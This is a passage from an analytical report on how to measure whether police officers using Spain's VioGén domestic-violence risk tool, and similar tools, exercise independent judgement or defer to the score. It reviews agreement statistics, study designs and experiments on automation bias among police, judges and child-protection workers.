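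The ministry should have much of this material, since officers using the system described in the 2018 book are asked whether they agree, which level they prefer and why. Publishing totals by level, direction and year would not expose any victim or reveal the formula's weights. The ministry has been reluctant to release even simpler data, and declined to give The New York Times the risk ratings of the 247 women whose current or former partners had killed them after a VioGén assessment.

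## What can a high agreement rate show about independent judgement?

If officers keep a tool's risk level in 95 percent of cases, they may have judged almost every case themselves and reached the same view as the tool, or they may have judged hardly any. To find out which, researchers would need to know what level the officers would have chosen without seeing the tool's, and the agreement rate doesn't show that.

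### One rate, many explanations

A simple formula shows the problem. Let d be the share of cases in which the officer defers and records the tool's level, whatever it is. In the other cases the officer forms an independent view, and q is the chance that this view matches the tool's level. Then:

agreement = d + (1 − d)q

If officers never defer and their own views match the tool's level 95 percent of the time, d is 0, q is 0.95 and agreement is 95 percent. Agreement is also 95 percent if they defer in 900 of 1,000 cases and match the tool in only 50 of the 100 they judge for themselves. Here d is 0.9 and q is 0.5, and officers record the tool's level in 950 cases.

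| Cases in which officers defer (d) | Chance that an independent view matches (q) | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 75% | 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 50% | 95% |

Officers changed the risk level in one case in 20, so they did not defer to the tool completely. The agreement rate is consistent with anything from no deference to nearly total deference.

If someone measured q, small differences in the agreement rate would imply much larger differences in how often officers defer. If q is 80 percent, officers defer in 75 percent of cases when agreement is 95 percent, but in only 50 percent when agreement is 90 percent. The gap between the old 95 percent figure for VioGén and the lower estimate from later records could therefore be more important than it looks.

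Deference changes an officer's recorded decision only when the officer would otherwise have disagreed with the tool. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own judgement, and leaves reliance undefined when the two are the same.

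The formula also simplifies officers' behaviour by treating deference as all or nothing. In practice, d would include officers who disagree with the tool but accept its risk level to avoid an argument or extra paperwork.

### When officers can only raise the level

Spanish officers may now raise VioGén's level but not lower it, so a different formula applies. Let u be the chance that an officer's independent view is higher than the tool's level. An override appears only when the officer does not defer and thinks the level is too low, which happens in (1 − d)u of cases. So:

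agreement = 1 − (1 − d)u

If officers keep the tool's risk level in 95 percent of cases and raise it in the other 5 percent, that agreement rate alone doesn't show how often they defer to the tool. If officers judging alone would have wanted more protection for 5 percent of women, they never defer. If they would have wanted it for 10 percent, they defer in half of those cases, and if they would have wanted it for 25 percent, they defer in 80 percent of those cases.

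When officers can raise the tool's risk level but not lower it, the agreement rate counts cases where they think the level is too high as agreement. Suppose officers judge 1,000 cases without deferring to the tool at all. They think the level is too low in 50 cases, too high in 300 and right in 650. They raise the level in the 50 but cannot lower it in the 300, so the agreement rate is 95 percent even though they disagreed with the tool in 35 percent of cases.

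A reader therefore needs to know which rule was in force to interpret an agreement rate, and this is uncertain for the Spanish figure from 2014.

A rule can also discourage reductions without banning them. Two English police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, have described plans for a machine-learning tool called DARAT (Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool). Officers would probably need more evidence to lower the risk level it proposes than to raise it. They would still record some reductions, but these would understate how often officers thought the level was too high.

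### Other sources of agreement

The officer supplies most of the answers from which the tool calculates its risk level, so the officer's judgement can shape the tool's result. An officer who already thinks the risk is high may read an ambiguous remark as a threat, and the tool may then return a high level. Such cases raise the agreement rate even though the officer has not deferred to the tool.

A high agreement rate between officers and the tool is weak evidence that the risk level is right, because both can rely on the same inaccurate account. If a frightened woman plays down the violence, the officer will underestimate the risk and enter answers that make the tool underestimate it too.

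Agreement is also easier to reach when most cases have the same risk level. If the tool rates 80 percent of cases as low risk, an officer who calls every case low will match it 80 percent of the time without distinguishing one woman from another. That officer could reach 95 percent agreement by deferring to the tool in only three quarters of cases and calling the rest low.

Accepting the recommended risk level usually takes less effort than changing it. Officers using VioGén, for example, have had to give reasons only when they disagreed. Raising the level also commits the police to more patrols and more frequent reassessments. An officer near the end of a shift who thinks a case is slightly worse than medium may accept the medium rating to avoid the extra work.

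Some organisations might reduce this imbalance by asking for a written reason whether officers accept or change a level. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends written reasons in both cases, along with audits of a sample of agreements. Accepting a level would then take more work, but officers might soon learn to paste in the same sentence each time, so auditors would need to check whether the reasons mention facts from the case.

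### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

Researchers often use a statistic called Cohen's kappa to adjust for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Suppose a tool grades 80 percent of cases low and 20 percent high, which is close to the split among VioGén's active cases in March 2013. If officers assigned levels in the same proportions without looking at the cases, both grades would be low in 64 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and high in 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), giving 68 percent agreement by chance.

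Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 95 percent observed agreement, kappa is (0.95 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.84. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect, so 0.84 looks impressive.

Kappa can't show how agreement came about. *Beyond kappa* explains that the calculation of chance agreement assumes the two raters' evaluations are uncorrelated. Officers who see the tool's level before recording their own may copy it, and an officer who copied every level would have a kappa of 1.

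Officers who exercise no judgement could also produce a kappa of 0.84. If they defer to the tool in about 84 percent of cases and assign levels at random in the rest, using the 80 to 20 split, they agree with it in all of the first group and 68 percent of the second, or 95 percent overall. Officers who examined every case carefully and disagreed with the tool in one out of 20 could have the same agreement rate and kappa.

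A low kappa is also hard to interpret. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two examiners graded the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether the dogs were suitable for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 eyes, or 88 percent, but kappa was only 0.18 because both approved nearly all the dogs. When the researchers changed the data so that the two grades were about equally common, but kept the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

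The examiners in that example worked without seeing each other's grades, so their agreement did reflect separate judgements. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement for each category as well. Agreement was 94 percent for "suitable" but only 22 percent for "not suitable". A police force could have the same problem if its officers and tool agreed about the many low-risk cases but rarely about the dangerous ones.

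Kappa can also be too low when raters are competent. If most women in a sample are at low risk, a good officer and a good tool will both grade most of them low. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that kappa counts much of this agreement as chance and does not account for the raters' expertise.

The number of risk levels also affects the agreement rate. A 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database lists VioGén's active cases at the end of February as 25,071 not appreciated, 26,691 low, 5,183 medium, 179 high and 10 extreme. If officers and the tool each assigned levels at random in those proportions, they would agree in 42 percent of cases. With the two lowest levels combined, they would agree in 83 percent. The 2025 reform could therefore have raised the agreement rate without any change in how officers think.

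### When agreement may be justified

High agreement may mean that both the tool and the officers assess risk well. Police training and VioGén's form both emphasise threats, jealousy and earlier violence, so a careful officer will often reach the same risk level as the formula. Similarly, if two experienced doctors read the same X-rays separately and agreed on 95 percent of them, their agreement would not be a cause for concern.

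Even deference to a tool can be sensible. Guo and colleagues treat the appropriate amount of reliance as the amount that produces the best expected results, given what the person can know at the time. If a tool is more reliable than an officer in every kind of case the officer can recognise, the officer should always follow it. The tool will sometimes be wrong, but the officer cannot tell when.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which people rely on AI appropriately only if they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from an accurate system may get good results but is merely complying. The disagreement is partly about the human's role. If the aim is to protect as many women as possible, complying with an accurate tool may be the best policy. If the officer is supposed to catch the tool's mistakes,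 an officer who always complies adds nothing, however accurate the tool is.

The argument for deference also depends on evidence that the tool predicts better than the officer. The British studies provide some evidence of this for formulas based on police records, but the Spanish studies provide none for VioGén.

Low agreement has its own problems, because people are inconsistent. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study in which stricter judges did not focus on the defendants most likely to break their release conditions. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a model can do better because it learns how judges usually decide, which leaves out some of the variation in their decisions on similar cases. The review also cites an estimate that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes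 when predicting misconduct.

Disagreement can also come from prejudice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research on bail in Kentucky, where low and moderate ratings were overridden more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An officer who distrusts immigrants, or who thinks that a "real" victim would have left sooner, may override a tool often and make the assessment worse each time.

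A force that wanted to look independent could order its officers to change one risk level in ten at random. Agreement would fall to 90 percent without anyone exercising judgement. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns more generally that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and that auditors also need to review individual cases.

### Recording a view before the score appears

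The most direct way to measure independent judgement is to have officers record their own risk rating before they see the tool's. Durham did this in its 2016 trial. In Spain, the software could prompt officers to choose one of the four levels after completing the form, then show them the automatic level and let them make a final decision.

Suppose officers record their own choice of risk level for 1,000 invented cases before seeing the tool's. Their choice matches the tool's level in 800 cases, is higher in 120 and is lower in 80. After seeing the tool's level, they raise it in 50 cases and accept it in the rest, so the agreement rate is 95 percent. But they originally disagreed with the tool in 20 percent of cases, and they accepted its level in 70 of the 120 cases, or 58 percent, where they had wanted a higher one. This method also records the 80 lower choices, which normally go unrecorded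 under the Spanish rule.

According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers measure the "switch fraction", the share of people who change their initial answer to the AI's. Others measure how far people move towards the AI's answer. For example, an officer who first put the chance of another attack at 20 percent, saw the tool's estimate of 40 percent and settled on 35 percent would have moved three quarters of the way.

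An officer who changes her view after seeing the tool's risk level may still be using her own judgement. She might, for example, reread the file and find a conviction that she had missed. Researchers need the officer's reasons to recognise such cases. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of clinicians using AI information, separates "confirmation", in which the clinician already had a plan that the AI supported, from "acceptance", in which the clinician had no plan and adopted the AI's. Many clinicians also agreed with the AI but denied that it had influenced them, and people do not always report accurately what influenced them.

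Asking officers for a first view also changes the judgement being measured. An officer who has to choose a level before seeing the tool's result will probably think harder about the case, so measured deference may be lower than in ordinary work. Officers who have used VioGén for years may have learned to guess its result, and their first choice may be a prediction of the tool's level rather than their own view of the danger. The extra thought may improve decisions, but officers at stations that don't ask for a first view may not think as hard.

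### Displaying the score at random

Researchers can also show the score in a random selection of cases and hide it in the rest. The two groups are similar on average, so any difference in agreement comes from seeing the score. When the score is hidden, the agreement rate is a direct estimate of q.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw a risk assessment tool's recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases where the judge did not see it and 75.5 percent of cases where the judge did. Putting 0.699 for q and 0.755 for agreement into the first formula gives a d of about 0.19. Most of the agreement would have happened anyway, which one could not tell from the 75.5 percent figure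 alone.

This estimate is uncertain and describes only the net effect. If the judge moved towards the recommendation in some cases and away from it in others, the movements would partly cancel out, and the score's real influence would be larger than the estimate. The comparison also does not show which decisions the score changed. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both approaches. Where the researchers had people's initial decisions, they counted how often those who disagreed with the AI accepted its advice. Otherwise, they estimated acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who did not.

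Police in Spain could have officers choose a risk level without seeing the tool's, then automatically apply the higher of the two. Every woman would still get at least the protection the formula requires, as she does under the current rule. This would address the objection police may raise that hiding the tool's level could endanger a woman.

### Cases with known errors

If officers exercise judgement, they should accept a wrong score less often than a correct one. A technical fault allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to test this among call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A tool gave each report a score from 1 to 20, but the software sometimes miscalculated the inputs, for example by returning a zero when the family had a record. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared reports that had been given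 similar scores but should have had different ones.

Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it was based on a wrong score, so they were not following the display blindly. However, they could see the family's correct records and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so the result may not apply to a new officer who has only the score and one interview.

The fault was also a particular kind of error, a calculation that used the wrong figures. A formula can underestimate the danger even when the answers are correct, and an officer might be good at catching one kind of mistake but not the other.

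Police can test officers on closed or fictional cases, some with a planted error, because they cannot deliberately show a false low risk level in a real case. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. Officers who know they are being tested may look harder than usual, so the results would measure their ability to notice errors more than how often they notice them on a busy night.

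Spain's interior ministry could also test officers' judgement when it introduces a new form. It could apply the new formula to old cases for which it has the necessary answers. If the new formula proved more accurate, the ministry could check whether officers had tended to raise the risk level in cases that the old formula rated too low.

### Comparing cases either side of a cut-off

Cases just below and just above a cut-off are almost the same, but the tool gives them different recommendations. If officers judged for themselves, their decisions would change little between the two. A sudden change in their decisions at the cut-off suggests that they were following the recommendation.

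DASH would suit this test well, because officers choose the grade freely but are advised to grade a case high at 14 yes answers. Suppose officers grade 46 percent of cases with 12 yes answers as high, and 48 percent of cases with 13. Without the advice, they would probably grade about 50 percent of cases with 14 as high. If they actually grade 80 percent as high, the advice has changed the grade in 30 of every 100 cases. Officers would otherwise have graded 50 of those 100 lower, so the deference rate among those 50 is 60 percent.

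Officers could spoil the comparison by adjusting the answers. An officer who wants to avoid a high grade might record a doubtful answer as a no and stop at 13 yes answers. Researchers can check for unusually many forms with 13 yes answers and unusually few with 14, or the reverse. The result also applies only to cases near the cut-off, where officers may be less certain and more willing to accept advice.

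The test works less well for VioGén under the current rule. Officers must accept a high level for a woman just above the cut-off even if they think it should be medium, so the jump reflects both deference to the tool and obedience to the rule. In Allegheny County, workers could reject the recommendation for the highest-scoring reports but needed a supervisor's approval. A jump at that cut-off would also reflect the approval rule, as well as any trust in the score.

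### What happened after officers changed the level

Outcomes can show whether officers' judgement is good, but that is separate from whether it is independent. An officer can form a view without help from the tool and still be wrong.

Checking only whether violence followed an override is misleading, because protection the officer added may have prevented an attack. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the "selective labels problem", in which a decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. For example, they can see whether a defendant released without cash bail commits another crime, but not what a defendant who had to pay bail would have done without it.

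Recording officers' first choices before they see the score would also help with this. Among women given the same risk level, and so broadly the same protection, researchers could compare those whose officers first wanted a higher level with those whose officers agreed from the start. If the first group suffered more violence, the officers knew something that the formula had missed, and they were wrong to defer to it. If there was no difference, deference probably did little harm. The comparison would be less clear if officers quietly gave extra attention to the women they were worried about.

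### What an agreement report should contain

Medical researchers have a checklist for studies of this kind, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies of 2011. As Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013) set out in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, it asks researchers to describe the raters and the sample, state whether the ratings were independent, and report the statistical uncertainty. A police force could adapt it. A report on how often officers follow a risk assessment tool should contain:

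- The tool, the version of the form, the dates and the rules in force, including whether officers could raise the level, lower it or both.
- The number of assessments and of women, with first assessments and reassessments counted separately. Repeated assessments of one woman are not independent of each other, and treating them as if they were makes a rate look more precise than it is.
- The number of cases that should have had an assessment but did not, and how the force handled incomplete forms.
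- What counts as agreement, and whether an officer who corrected an answer and then accepted the new level counts as having agreed.
- A table of every proposed level against every recorded level. Readers can use it to work out increases, reductions, agreement at each level and kappa for themselves.
- A margin of error for the main rates.
- Whether officers recorded their own view before seeing the tool's level and, if they did, how often that view was higher, lower or the same. If they did not, the report should state that the agreement rate does not measure independent judgement.
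- The range of rates across officers and stations, with the officers' training and experience.
- Officers' reasons for changing levels, the time they spent on assessments, and the results of a check on a random sample of cases in which they agreed.
- Later recorded violence among women whose level officers kept, raised or lowered, together with the protection that police actually gave them.

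## What do experiments show about people who see a risk score before deciding?

The idea of automation bias comes from research on pilots. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out a simple simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, while others had only their instruments, which were always right. The students with the aid did worse, missing problems that it did not flag (omission errors) and following its recommendations even when the instruments showed that they were wrong (commission errors).

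Police officers could make both errors. For example, an officer makes a commission error by sending patrols to a house because the screen shows "high", even though the file shows that the man is in prison.

In a 2010 review of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people miss problems a decision aid fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. Experts and beginners made both errors, whether working alone or in teams, and training and instructions did not prevent them.

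It is uncertain how far this applies to violence risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, where a correct answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Checking whether an engine is on fire is an example. Studies of forecasting have more often found algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes. An officer judging whether a man will attack again is making a forecast, and has no second instrument that is always right to check the tool against.

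### Dutch officers choosing where to intercept a suspect

The main experiment with serving police officers comes from the Netherlands. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, gave 124 street-level officers an online survey with three short scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the suspects had fled, and the officer had to choose one of two places to intercept them. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

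The researchers had first interviewed officers to find out which place most would consider obvious. Cash machine robbers, for example, usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so the obvious place was near the motorway entrance. The system recommended either the obvious place or the other one, at random, with or without a short reason. This design isolates the effects of whether advice fits the usual police view and whether it comes with an explanation.

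Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings for the 294 scenarios they completed.

| Recommended place | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The obvious one | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other one | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the obvious recommendation more, by 0.38 points after statistical adjustment, or about a third of the usual spread between their ratings. They still rated the less obvious recommendation nearly 5 out of 7, so they did not distrust the system in general.

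Selten and colleagues conclude that officers "trust and follow" advice that confirms their professional judgement. The evidence for "follow" is weaker, because the article does not directly compare how often officers followed each kind of advice. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it, with each extra point of trust multiplying the odds by about 1.28. If half of the officers would follow the less obvious advice, the extra trust in the more obvious advice, which fits the usual view, would raise that share only slightly, to about 52 percent. The more obvious advice may also influence officers in ways that the trust ratings missed, so the full effect could be larger.

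The experiment also had a group of officers who saw both places but no recommendation. The article omits this group, but the master's thesis on the same experiment (Selten, 2021) reports the officers' choices. In the burglary scenario they split evenly between the two places, so there was no common view for the recommendation to match. In the other two scenarios they clearly preferred the place the researchers had expected.

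One scenario, about a stabbing, produced signs of automation bias. Only 8 percent of officers without advice chose the less obvious place, but significantly more chose it when the system recommended it without an explanation. Selten describes this as an 84 percent increase in probability. An increase of that size would raise the share from 8 to about 15 percent, or one or two more officers in a group of about 25, too few to be statistically significant. The 84 percent figure may come from a mistaken conversion of the odds, in which case the real increase was larger.

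When Selten combined all three scenarios, recommending the obvious place made officers more likely to choose it, but recommending the less obvious place had no significant effect on their choice. The thesis and the article both interpret this pattern as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's existing beliefs.

A difficulty with that interpretation is that the experiment did not record what each officer thought before seeing the advice. Advice counted as "matching" if it agreed with what officers usually think, even if the officer receiving it disagreed. Suppose 70 of 100 officers would choose the motorway without advice, and 80 choose it when the system recommends it. The extra ten would otherwise have chosen the other place. For them, the advice either contradicted their own choice or settled a doubt, so they may have been deferring to it. Many may have been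 in doubt, since officers rated their confidence in their decisions at only about 50 out of 100.

The results therefore suggest that Dutch officers do not accept whatever a screen shows. They are less useful for distinguishing officers who used the advice to confirm a view they already held from those who had no firm view and adopted the advice.

### Retired officers and a study in progress

A later Dutch experiment did record people's own choices first. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, recruited 12 recently retired police officers and 180 members of the public with no police experience. Serving officers were reluctant to take part because of debate about the European Union's AI Act.

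Participants read investigation notes and chose which of several crime hotspots police should patrol. They then saw an AI assistant's choice and could keep their own, switch to the assistant's or pick another. They had three minutes for each of eight rounds, and gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one. The assistant was right in four rounds, and the notes pointed to the right answer in five.

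On average, the retired officers chose correctly in four rounds and the public in three. They would have done at least as well by following the notes every time. Having two sources, each right about half the time, did not lead to better decisions than either one alone, because participants could not tell which to believe in a given round.

Half of the retired officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the recommendation. Twelve members of the public, by contrast, said that when an explanation was hard to follow they took the assistant's answer because checking it was too much effort. Experience may explain this difference, but 12 retired officers are too few to establish it. Most of those officers had also held senior posts, and a new recruit on a night shift may behave more like the public.

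The College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* describes a master's project at Brunel University in which people with police or intelligence experience assess a deliberately ambiguous counter-terrorism case. One group sees no risk score, while four others see a simulated score with a stated accuracy and a suggested action. The researcher also wants to know whether people feel less responsible for a decision once a system seems to have settled the uncertainty. The project has no published results. The researcher aims to recruit about 24 people per group, so the project will probably detect only large differences.

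None of these experiments involves a domestic violence victim or a questionnaire that the officer fills in.

### Public officials and stereotypes

The Dutch police experiment built on work by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who studied whether people in public-sector roles follow advice selectively. Participants considered teachers' performance and saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Because the advice was the same in both cases, the comparison isolates the effect of attributing it to an algorithm.

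Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In a second experiment, they varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this was equally true whether the advice came from an expert or an algorithm.

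The participants in those two experiments were members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because an algorithm treated foreign nationality as a risk. If that explanation is right, selective adherence depends on how alert officials are to discrimination, and might return as they forget the scandal.

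In police work, selective adherence could mean that officers accept a low risk rating more readily when a woman does not fit their idea of a "real" victim.

### Child protection workers with real cases

Child protection is a different profession from policing, but studies of it include real decisions about possible violence in the home, which the police studies lack. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after Allegheny County introduced its score for reports of child maltreatment. They then examined how workers responded to the wrong scores produced by the software fault.

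The comparison over time shows that the tool influenced which reports workers investigated. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after the county introduced it, probably because the county investigates as many as it can afford. But among reports that scored high enough that workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop them, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. Part of that increase may come from the approval rule itself.

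The fault lets researchers look for omission and commission errors separately. Workers avoided many omission errors. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15 on the 20-point scale, they investigated nearly 60 percent of the reports whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Among reports that should have had the highest scores, they investigated roughly the same share however low the displayed score was, even when it was wrong by more than 12 points.

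The workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, they treated reports with overestimated scores much like those with correct scores. In the highest band, they investigated 66 percent of all reports that the system flagged as needing approval to drop, and 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. Not all of these investigations were errors, since a report can warrant investigation for reasons the score does not measure.

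An officer using VioGén has fewer ways to detect a wrong risk level than the Allegheny workers, who could check the score against the family's records. If a fact never came up in the officer's interview, it may be missing from both the formula and the officer's own knowledge.

Experience may also matter. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline staff, found that less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the scores than those of senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. The newer workers may have deferred more to the tool, or may have learned to weigh cases much as it does. Either way, an organisation that relies on people to catch errors could lose some of that ability as senior staff retire.

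*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in another American county, has the strongest design. It covered 4,681 cases in which teams of about five social workers decided whether to investigate a report. In randomly selected cases, the team could look at a score from 1 to 20 for the child's chance of entering foster care within two years. Teams chose to use the score in at least 73 percent of these cases. Because access to the score was assigned at random, the trial isolates the effect of access on the children as well as on the decisions.

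Hospital admissions of children for injuries were 21 percent lower in the group with access to the score. Teams in this group used information that the score did not contain to shift investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm. They did not investigate more families overall, and the fall in admissions did not come from investigating more of the children with high scores. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that they spent more time on family structure and on what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved the teams the work of piecing together the family's history.

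The score improved decisions even though workers did not follow it mechanically, so a tool can be useful even if people follow it at a low rate. The study also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone, and found that teams with access to it would probably have done better. This estimate relies on modelling, because no child's case was left to the algorithm.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If police officers did the same with VioGén, they might leave a medium rating unchanged because nobody had discussed it.

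### Judges and prison staff

Judges have more independence than police officers and usually more time. In the Wisconsin trial that hid a risk recommendation in randomly chosen cases, seeing it raised judges' agreement with it by only about six percentage points. *Man and machine* also reports that seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often decisions turned out wrong in either direction.

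*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020, and called it "useless" and "a waste of time". The study used interviews with 15 criminal judges and eight other people in the justice system rather than an experiment. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss contacted took part, but the state sentencing commission's own early analysis also found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

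The reasons had more to do with how the courts worked than with distrust of computers. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed most of what the instrument displayed. A judge saw only the words "Additional Information" for a low-risk or high-risk defendant, and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" was a suggestion to order a background report, which judges in some counties already did routinely. The commission had also informed judges poorly about the tool. Even judges who supported risk assessment in general saw little point in this version.

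The risk level VioGén assigns triggers compulsory measures, so an officer can't easily ignore it. Findings about judges who disregard optional advice are therefore weak evidence of what Spanish officers do.

Judges in Virginia followed the state's sentencing tool selectively. Pruss cites research showing that they sentenced Black defendants more harshly than other defendants with the same score. But their departures from the tool also spared some young people the longer sentences it would have produced, since it counted youth as a risk. *Man and machine* reports that the tool's recommendations lost influence over time, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were becoming dependent on them.

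The review describes a study of 62 judges that helps show what separates useful overrides from harmful ones. Some judges did better than the algorithm. They considered relevant facts beyond the score, and were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. Judges who did worse also looked beyond the score, but they were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor guide to whether someone would break their release conditions.

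Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will be violent or reoffend. Manuel Portela, Carlos Castillo and colleagues tested an experimental machine-learning version with crowdsourced participants, students, and professionals including RisCanvi users. Participants predicted whether a released prisoner would return to prison within two years. The algorithm's support generally made their predictions more accurate. In discussions afterwards, professionals rejected a fully automatic system but saw value in using an algorithm for training or to double-check a difficult case. In VioGén, by contrast, the computed level comes first and the officer checks it.

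### Ways to reduce deference

Having people decide before they see the advice should make it harder for them to adopt the tool's view without thinking. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with members of the public in 2021. They also tested making people wait for the AI's answer and showing it only if they asked. These methods reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. The police officers who most need such methods might therefore benefit least from them.

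A first decision can also make people too attached to their own view. *Man and machine* describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people with advice made better predictions than people without it, but still did worse than the algorithm alone. If a tool is more accurate than the officer, a method that makes officers hold on to their first view will preserve some of their mistakes.

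The police evidence does not show whether it helps to have people give their own answer before they see the computer's. Everyone in the study by Mehrotra and colleagues answered first, as did the custody officers in Durham's trial, so neither had a comparison group that saw the computer's answer straight away. Testing this would require officers to handle similar cases both ways.

Making people accountable to others for their decisions may also reduce automation bias, as it did in earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. It may not help if officers have to give reasons only when they disagree with the tool. No published police experiment has compared that rule with one that requires reasons whichever risk level an officer chooses, although a force could run one cheaply by giving different stations different forms.

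Explanations have been tested the most with police, but the results are disappointing. In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, trust was only 0.13 points higher with an explanation. The plausible range ran from 0.13 points lower to 0.40 higher, so a small benefit is possible but not established. The thesis found no significant effect on officers' choices either.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared explanations in text, pictures or both with no explanation. None of the explanations helped participants follow the assistant when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Among the retired officers, the combined version raised average trust to 61 on a scale from minus 100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other versions, but did not improve their decisions. Only 12 officers were divided among the four versions, so even the difference in trust is uncertain. Still, it illustrates how an explanation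 may make people more comfortable with a system without helping them notice its errors.

Other research is mixed. Selten and colleagues cite one study in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes and another in which explanations persuaded them to accept wrong advice. The content of the explanations may account for some of the difference. If an explanation lists threats and jealousy as the reasons for a medium rating, the officer learns what the formula counted, but not that it has no question about a brother who is about to move out. A list of what the tool does not consider might be more useful, but neither Dutch study tested one.

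### When people over-follow, under-follow or choose

Reviewers draw different but compatible general conclusions. *Man and machine* concludes that research on judges does not suggest over-reliance. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, concludes that most research shows people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Both can be true because a judge who often overrides a tool for poor reasons is neither deferring to it nor correcting its mistakes.

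People are most likely to over-follow a tool when it has nearly always been right before, when checking it takes effort and when they have other things to do. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues links over-following to time pressure and complex tasks. People are also more likely to over-follow when they have no strong view, like the members of the public who accepted the assistant's answer because the explanation was too difficult.

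People tend to follow advice too little when it adds nothing they can use, as in Pennsylvania, or when they have seen the tool fail. They can follow it selectively only if they have some discretion and a prior belief, which may be professional knowledge or prejudice. The Allegheny workers used their knowledge to correct wrong scores, while the judges in Kentucky and Virginia departed from recommendations in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants.

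These conditions can occur together in one police station. An experienced domestic violence officer might reject a low rating because the man's behaviour resembles a case that ended badly. A traffic officer handling a first domestic violence report, with no such case to recall, might accept the same rating. An experiment that reports only an average would not show this difference.

The survey experiments resemble this work only loosely. Choosing between two roads takes a few seconds, and nobody gets hurt if the officer in the survey is wrong. Selten acknowledges that a survey cannot reproduce the mental load of a real incident, which is one of the main causes of automation bias. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how much officers over-follow advice. But a participant with nothing at stake may accept advice that a worried officer would question, so the experiments could also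 overestimate it.

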